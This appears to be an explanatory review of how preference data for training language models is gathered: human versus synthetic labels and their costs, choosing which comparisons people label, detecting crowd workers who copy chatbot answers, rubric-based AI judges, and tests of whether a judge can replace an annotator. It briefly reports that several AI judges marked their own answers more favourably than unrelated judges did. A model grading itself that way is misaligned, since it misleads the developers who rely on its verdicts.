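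In experiments on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data caught up on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, which paid for 10,000 pairs. It never caught up on summaries. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training but only 20% of the time after 230 human examples. The model needed about 6,000 human examples to recover.

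These conclusions depend heavily on the price of a human label. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but published prices vary much more. At the 10 cents that *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives as its lowest cost, 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000, the largest amount the researchers spent on synthetic data. At Mercor's average rate and five minutes a pair, they would cost $72,000. The researchers also used an AI judge to decide which trained model gave better answers. The judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. But the study covered general helpfulness and summaries, where a typical preference may be good enough, so it doesn't show that cheap AI labels can replace people on contested questions.

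Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes ended up worse than before training, while those trained on choices by annotators who were given instructions improved steadily. One possible reason is that a funny comment can get more votes than a helpful one.

On a $13,000 budget with 95% to 99% spent on human labels, mixing human and synthetic data did worse on average than using the better of the two alone. But the researchers did not select which pairs people should judge, and they suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next.

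### Sending people the comparisons that need them

Several methods choose which comparisons people label. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels everything first. A reward model trained on those labels then helps identify the pairs that were probably hard for the language model, and people label only those. The paper reports matching the quality of fully human annotation while saving most of the human effort. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2025), takes a similar approach, learning which comparisons to send to people and which to an AI.

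*ACT as Human* (2025) gives a rule for how much human annotation to buy. If an AI labels 85% of items correctly, people ideally need to relabel only the other 15%. The AI that looks for errors will miss some, so the researchers recommend a buffer. An extra 10% nearly closed the gap in the trained model's performance on four of six datasets and greatly reduced it on the other two. The rule works only when labels are right or wrong, because it calculates the budget from the AI's error rate, which doesn't exist for contested questions.

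Even without AI labels, a developer can choose which pairs to show people, which Liu and colleagues describe as a problem of experimental design. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information one more label gives about a score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share of people who prefer the first answer. That product is 0.25 for a predicted even split and 0.09 for a 90 to 10 split, so labels on close pairs give more information. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method designed to choose informative pairs produced better annotations on a small budget. The researchers tested the resulting dataset but not a chatbot trained on it.

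This kind of selection can waste labels on contested questions. If people really are evenly split over whether a condolence message should mention God, a rule that chooses pairs only by their expected split will keep buying labels for that pair, even after the first few hundred have established the split. Some methods also estimate how reliable each annotator is and ask the reliable ones more often. Such a method can rate an annotator who firmly holds a minority view as unreliable, and would then spend the budget on people who agree with the majority.

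Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October, address the question of whose labels to buy. In their method, a small model first predicts from a person's profile which answer that person would prefer. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. The method then buys true labels one at a time, choosing the one with the highest value. In one of its two main settings, that value is roughly

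value = expected error × priority × (U + 0.5)^(−6)

U measures how well the existing labels represent the person, with 1 as a perfect score. Priority doubles for members of a group the developer has chosen to favour. Because of the last term, a label from someone with a U of 0.7 is worth 2.5 times as much as one from someone with a U of 0.9, all else being equal.

The method estimates the expected error by comparing the small model's prediction with the average prediction of three other models. Suppose the small model predicts a 90% chance that a user would prefer the secular condolence message, but the others average 30%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, so this comparison goes near the front of the queue for annotation. If the others also average 90%, the expected error is only 0.09 and annotators will probably never see the comparison. They could therefore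 miss a mistake that all the models share, and the 21 models in the five-country survey did all lean towards secular values. Sending annotators a small random sample of the comparisons with low expected error would help to expose such mistakes.

A model trained with true labels for 20% of comparisons and AI predictions for the rest achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that came from using true labels throughout. The best competing method achieved 50% to 59%. At $7.17 per label, buying 20,000 labels instead of 100,000 would cut the cost from $717,000 to about $143,000. But the published figures imply that replacing all the AI predictions with true labels improved the model by only about one or two percentage points on the researchers' measure.

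The "true" labels in these training tests were also synthetic preferences of invented people. In a small check, 13 human raters ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited the invented users. On average, they ranked the method's answers about level with those of a model trained on every true label, although that model's answers came first more often (38% compared with 27%). It is still unclear whether the savings would be as large with real annotators, who are harder to predict and sometimes change their minds.

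### Annotators who pass the work to AI

A developer who pays for human labels may receive AI labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing. 100 of them had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed AI-written answers. Some of the other 56 may have missed them, since researchers with more than five years' experience reported them more often (60%). Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

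The most common warning signs were a style typical of AI and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings and attention checks. When they found suspect answers, 57% excluded at least some, but 14% included some without any special treatment.

These figures concern written answers, so they apply most directly to critiques and criteria. A preference label is a single click, which is easy to fake and has no writing style that could reveal a chatbot's use. An annotator who pastes each pair into a chatbot charges the developer $7.17 for a label the developer could have bought for a cent or two. Short time limits and pay per task make this more tempting. Besides wasting money, the practice replaces the views of a panel recruited for its different backgrounds with those of one model.

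*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect labels copied from a chatbot without knowing the right answers. An older approach credits annotators for agreeing with each other, but two people who copy the same chatbot will agree nearly all the time. In the new method, the company collects its own AI labels and counts only the agreement that those labels can't explain.

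Suppose the company's AI prefers answer A in 100 pairs. Ana and Ben, working honestly, each choose A in 80 of them. They both choose A in 70 pairs and both choose B in 10, so they match 80% of the time. Ana's choice on one pair would match Ben's choice on a different pair 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, the same rate as if their choices were unrelated. Ana's score is the difference, 0.12. It is above zero because she and Ben both noticed something in certain pairs that the AI missed. Now suppose Cara copies the AI and chooses A every time. She also matches Ben on 80% of pairs, but her choice on one pair would match his on a different pair 80% of the time too, so her score is zero. The method repeats this for the pairs in which the AI prefers B and averages the results.

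The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons by replacing some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. The method ranked a randomly chosen honest annotator above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best older methods. The method relies on the company using an AI similar to the one the cheaters use, and it is not designed to catch people who read the pair carefully and then blend their own view with the chatbot's.

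A detection rate of 85% is still too low to justify withholding pay. If 15% of annotators cheat, the scores of cheating and honest annotators follow bell curves of equal width, and the company flags the lowest-scoring 15%, nearly half of those flagged will be honest. On contested questions, some of these honest annotators will be people with unusual opinions, because annotators get credit only for insights that others share. A safer response is to ask flagged annotators to judge a few new pairs in a live session and explain their choices as they go.

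## Rubrics and AI judges as substitutes for direct human labels

Many developers now use language models to label responses. People write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a model called an AI judge grades responses against it. People then use their judgement once, when they write the rubric, instead of for every answer.

To turn a rubric into a reward, the developer gives the judge a prompt, a response and the criteria. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts:

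S = Σ wi·si / Σ wi

Here si is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wi is the weight of that criterion. Some judges give partial credit. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, as it would with scores from a reward model.

### One request under two rubrics

Suppose a user wants a condolence message for the religious family of a colleague who has died. Message A promises to pray for the family, but is too long for a card. Message B is short and secular, but says the colleague had three children when the user said two. Two people write rubrics with the same four criteria but different weights.

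| Criterion | Message A | Message B | First writer's weight | Second writer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the user's details right | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Fits on a card (under 80 words) | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Acknowledges the family's faith | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| Doesn't profess a belief the sender hasn't mentioned | No | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| **Score** | | | A 67%, B 33% | A 44%, B 56% |

Annotators who compared these messages directly might disagree for several reasons. Some would not notice that the number of children is wrong, and a judge that reliably checks the user's details removes that source of disagreement. Others might have pictured an email instead of a card. The rubric's word limit settles this because the rubric's writer has already assumed a card for everyone.

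The judge gives the same verdicts under both rubrics, but the writers' disagreement about religion is now in the weights, so the first rubric rewards the prayer and the second rewards the secular message. A third writer might leave out one of the religious criteria. The second rubric also rewards a message with a factual mistake, because a message can make up for the mistake on other criteria. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any message with a factual mistake, but that is also a decision about what matters most.

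The criteria also leave some room for interpretation. If a message says the man is "at peace now", one judge may count that as acknowledging the family's faith and another may not. Physicians applying HealthBench's written criteria still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases.

Separate criteria do have an advantage over a vote between A and B, which can't score any other message. A short, accurate message expressing hope that the family's faith will comfort them, without claiming to share it, would get full marks under both rubrics.

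### Yes-or-no principles from written comments

Developers can also get criteria from comments that annotators have already written. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, which extracts principles with yes-or-no answers from such comments. If an annotator writes that an answer describes both drug trials accurately but buries the warning for elderly patients, the comment yields "accurate information: yes" and "warning easy to find: no".

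The researchers then train a reward model to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. Because the principle is an input, a developer can choose which qualities to reward after the model has been trained, whereas a Bradley-Terry model combines everything annotators liked into one score.

These models outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data. Their best scores were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests of how often a model picks the better response. The JudgeBench score was the highest on the public leaderboard in September 2025. Wang and colleagues also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, an open model. The trained model matched or beat OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general tests and cost less than 5% as much to run.

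JudgeBench uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, so a high score is weak evidence that a judge handles contested questions well. On contested questions, "appropriately cautious: yes" is still one annotator's opinion, and a second annotator's comment on the same answer may lead to a "no". The comments may also be poor evidence of why annotators made their choices, since many participants in Wu's experiment sincerely justified choices they had never made.

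### Showing the judge a good answer

A developer can show the judge a good answer instead of describing one. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges a reference answer to consult while evaluating other responses. Weaker judges became much more accurate with references from frontier models. Stronger judges also improved with high-quality references, such as those written by people.

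The researchers then had two small models judge answers with access to the reference, and trained each model on its own verdicts. The table shows the models' final scores on two tests of general helpfulness and their average gains over two other training methods.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Average gain over imitating the references | 20.2 points | 17.1 points |
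| Average gain over self-judging without references | 5.3 points | 3.6 points |

By subtraction, self-judging without references beat imitation by about 15 points on AlpacaEval and 13.5 on Arena-Hard, so most of the gain over imitation came from learning from judgements rather than from the references. The final models performed about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, a strong reward model. Both tests use AI judges to compare answers, so they could miss faults that such judges tend to overlook.

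On a contested request, choosing the reference answer has much the same effect as choosing the weights in a rubric. If the reference condolence message includes a prayer, the judge will probably favour other messages with prayers, so the developer has taken a side without writing a criterion that anyone could object to.

### How closely rubric scores match experts

Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for about 5,000 HealthBench conversations. Repeating that work for every new product would be expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, built a reusable alternative called RubricsTree for chatbots that answer health questions using people's own data, such as readings from wearable sensors. A panel led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real queries and developed more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For each new query, a language model selects the relevant criteria, and a judge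 then applies them.

The researchers compared RubricsTree with an earlier method that scores responses on broad principles. Six experts who had not helped write the criteria provided the human verdicts.

| Type of query | Kappa with experts, earlier method | Kappa with experts, RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.431 | 0.787 |
| Health data | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Action plans | 0.364 | 0.806 |
| Symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |
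| Explanations | 0.304 | 0.657 |

Agreement was perfect for health data, where the judge can check many points against the user's records, and lowest for explanations, where more depends on judgement. These kappas compare verdicts on individual criteria, so they are good evidence that experts and judges answer narrow questions the same way, but not that the criteria cover everything the experts care about.

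RubricsTree divides weight equally at every branch of its tree. With four main branches, each gets a quarter of the total, so a criterion counts for a twentieth in a branch with five criteria and an eighth in a branch with two. Zhang and colleagues use this rule to avoid the bias of setting weights by hand, but the weights then depend on how the experts grouped the criteria. If the experts split one of the two criteria in the smaller branch into two narrower ones, those two would together count for a sixth instead of an eighth, and the other criterion would drop to a twelfth.

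Qwen models trained with RubricsTree as a reward improved their HealthBench scores by up to 66.7%. This gain is relative, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 would count as about 67%.

An AI can also write the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this on Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product that turns recordings of medical consultations into updates to patients' records. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, two working independently on each case. Each clinician first picked the best and worst of three to five notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score.

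Of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created, 3,060 (53%) reproduced their own author's choice, though some of the others may have been early drafts. The researchers used 1,646 of the rubrics that passed and report a median gap of 82.9% between the best and worst notes. This figure overstates how well a typical first attempt would work, because the acceptance rule had already excluded rubrics with no gap.

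OpenAI's o3 wrote another rubric for each case, at roughly a thousandth of the cost. An AI judge then used the clinicians' and o3's rubrics to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. Shah and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the first four versions, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. For later versions, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and o3's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. If there were no ties, o3's rubric and a clinician's put 71% to 73% of pairs in the same order, and two clinicians' rubrics did so for 69% to 72%.

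The later notes were also better. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes got full marks. The rankings then depended on small differences, an effect the researchers call ceiling compression. They attribute the change partly to this effect and partly to better AI rubrics, although o3 wrote all of them. The study therefore supports using AI rubrics alongside clinicians' rubrics, but it doesn't show that o3 had learned to judge notes as well as a clinician. The AI rubrics also covered only how accurately a note recorded the consultation, not whether the treatment was sensible.

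AI judges come close to experts on medical questions with known answers. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine AI judges mark chatbots' answers to exam-style questions. The best judge agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.694, while individual physicians agreed with the consensus of the other physicians at 0.709. But four of the five judges that had also answered the questions marked their own answers more favourably than unrelated judges did. This bias would be a particular concern when a model trains on its own verdicts.

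### Judging research proposals

AI judges have done much worse on a task that depends more on experts' opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI judges can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers used a 1-to-5 scale to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

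The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these preferences 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that people would match them 77% of the time, based on scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one. On 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

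The human figure of 77% comes from carefully selected, fairly clear cases, and models still did poorly on them. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues from another pair 53% of the time. Afterwards they matched 49% of the time overall, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was 68% when the researcher was strongly confident, which was true of only 65 of 353 comparisons.

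Some of the models' failures came from not following the rubric, which told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when both proposals answered the same question, the judges' written explanations gave this as the main reason for 42% of their verdicts. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a judge's stated probability by up to 25 points.

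A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and then an hour of discussion. More time might change which proposals they preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better.

### Picking a winner when people disagree

AI judges pick a winner as consistently on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agree, according to *Diverging Preferences*. Tests that rely on such judges therefore penalise a model for refusing an unsafe request or asking what an ambiguous one means, even when many annotators would have preferred that response. The researchers found examples in WildBench, one of the three tests Wang and colleagues used to evaluate their trained model. *Diverging Preferences* suggests identifying and removing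 disputed pairs from such tests.

Using a judge like this in training removes close splits from the reward, as a majority vote does. Letting judges abstain may not solve this. In the German study, physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder, but seven of the nine judges abstained in no more than 0.51% of their evaluations.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A judge's agreement with the majority label is hard to interpret on its own, because individual annotators don't always agree with the majority either. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose to measure what happens when a judge takes one annotator's place. The test, called AltRA-Test, has four steps:

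1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
4. Repeat this many times (300 in the experiments). The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays within a set margin of the human panel's in at least 95% of the repeats.

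The margin is 10% of the human panel's disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − α). On MultiPref, the human panel's α was 0.28, so the margin is 0.072 and the mixed panel's α must stay above about 0.21. The mixed panel's α averaged 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.19 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt style, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). When each judge could use the best of up to five styles, this rose to 95 (47%). The second figure is probably too high, because a judge with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. All the judges passed for a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed for a dataset about loneliness, where the human panel's alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

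About 100 items are often enough for the test. Collecting three labels for each item, at five minutes a label and Mercor's average rate, would cost about $2,150. But the test isn't informative when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, judges that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for tasks with an alpha of at least 0.2.

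A judge can also pass by always picking the majority's answer. Suppose 75% of annotators favour one answer in every pair, and that answer comes first in half the pairs. The human panel's alpha is then 0.25. The judge raises the mixed panel's alpha to 0.42 and passes easily, although it never picks the minority's answer. For studies of disagreement, the researchers offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a judge for raising agreement too much. In this example, the upper limit on alpha would be 0.325, so the judge would fail.

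Another version tests each group of annotators separately. On the 350 DICES conversations, four judges passed with labels from the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed in the Latinx group. Some failures are likely in 13 tests, since a judge with a 90% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. Chance is a less likely explanation for three failures in the same group, though the judges were compared with the same human labels, so chance could have affected all three in the same way. Human alpha on this dataset was also only 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend the test.

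### When the labels used to check the judge are wrong

AltRA-Test compares judges with annotators, so it can't show whether the annotators are right. Suppose annotators compare pairs of medical answers, and in a fifth of the pairs the more readable answer ends with a dangerous dose. Annotators skip the ending, so 95% of them choose the dangerous answer in those pairs, while 95% choose the better answer in the rest. If the first and second answers each win half the time, the human panel's alpha is 0.81, and a judge passes only if the mixed panel's alpha stays above 0.79.

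| Judge | Agreement with an annotator | Alpha of the mixed panel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the annotators' favourite | 95% | 0.87 | Passes |
| Always picks the better answer | 77% | 0.63 | Fails |

The test passes the judge that is wrong about every dangerous dose and fails the one that is always right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect errors that judges share with annotators. It worked well on a set of photographs with known contents, where it passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But annotators were right about those photographs 94% of the time, and nobody can confirm that they are that accurate on contested questions.

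Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have justified AI judges mainly by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, which may not be valid themselves. The judge and the annotators may also have answered different questions. In a widely used set of summaries, annotators received a definition of fluency. Of three papers that tested AI judges on this set, one gave the judge no definition and another wrote a new one.

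A second AI judge isn't necessarily an independent check. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests safety judges as a source of rewards, includes ten harmful responses that such a judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. The human labels were uncertain too. Two annotators labelled 200 responses and disagreed on 29, and for those the researchers used the label from the annotator they had designated in advance.

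Developers can test an AI judge without relying on human labels if they know how to make an answer worse. Zhang and colleagues gave a health chatbot inaccurate user data or inappropriate instructions, and RubricsTree scored the resulting responses lower than the originals more than 93% of the time. A developer could also insert a dangerous dose into a good drug answer and check whether the judge's score falls. This doesn't work for adding a prayer to a condolence message, because people disagree about whether that makes the message worse.
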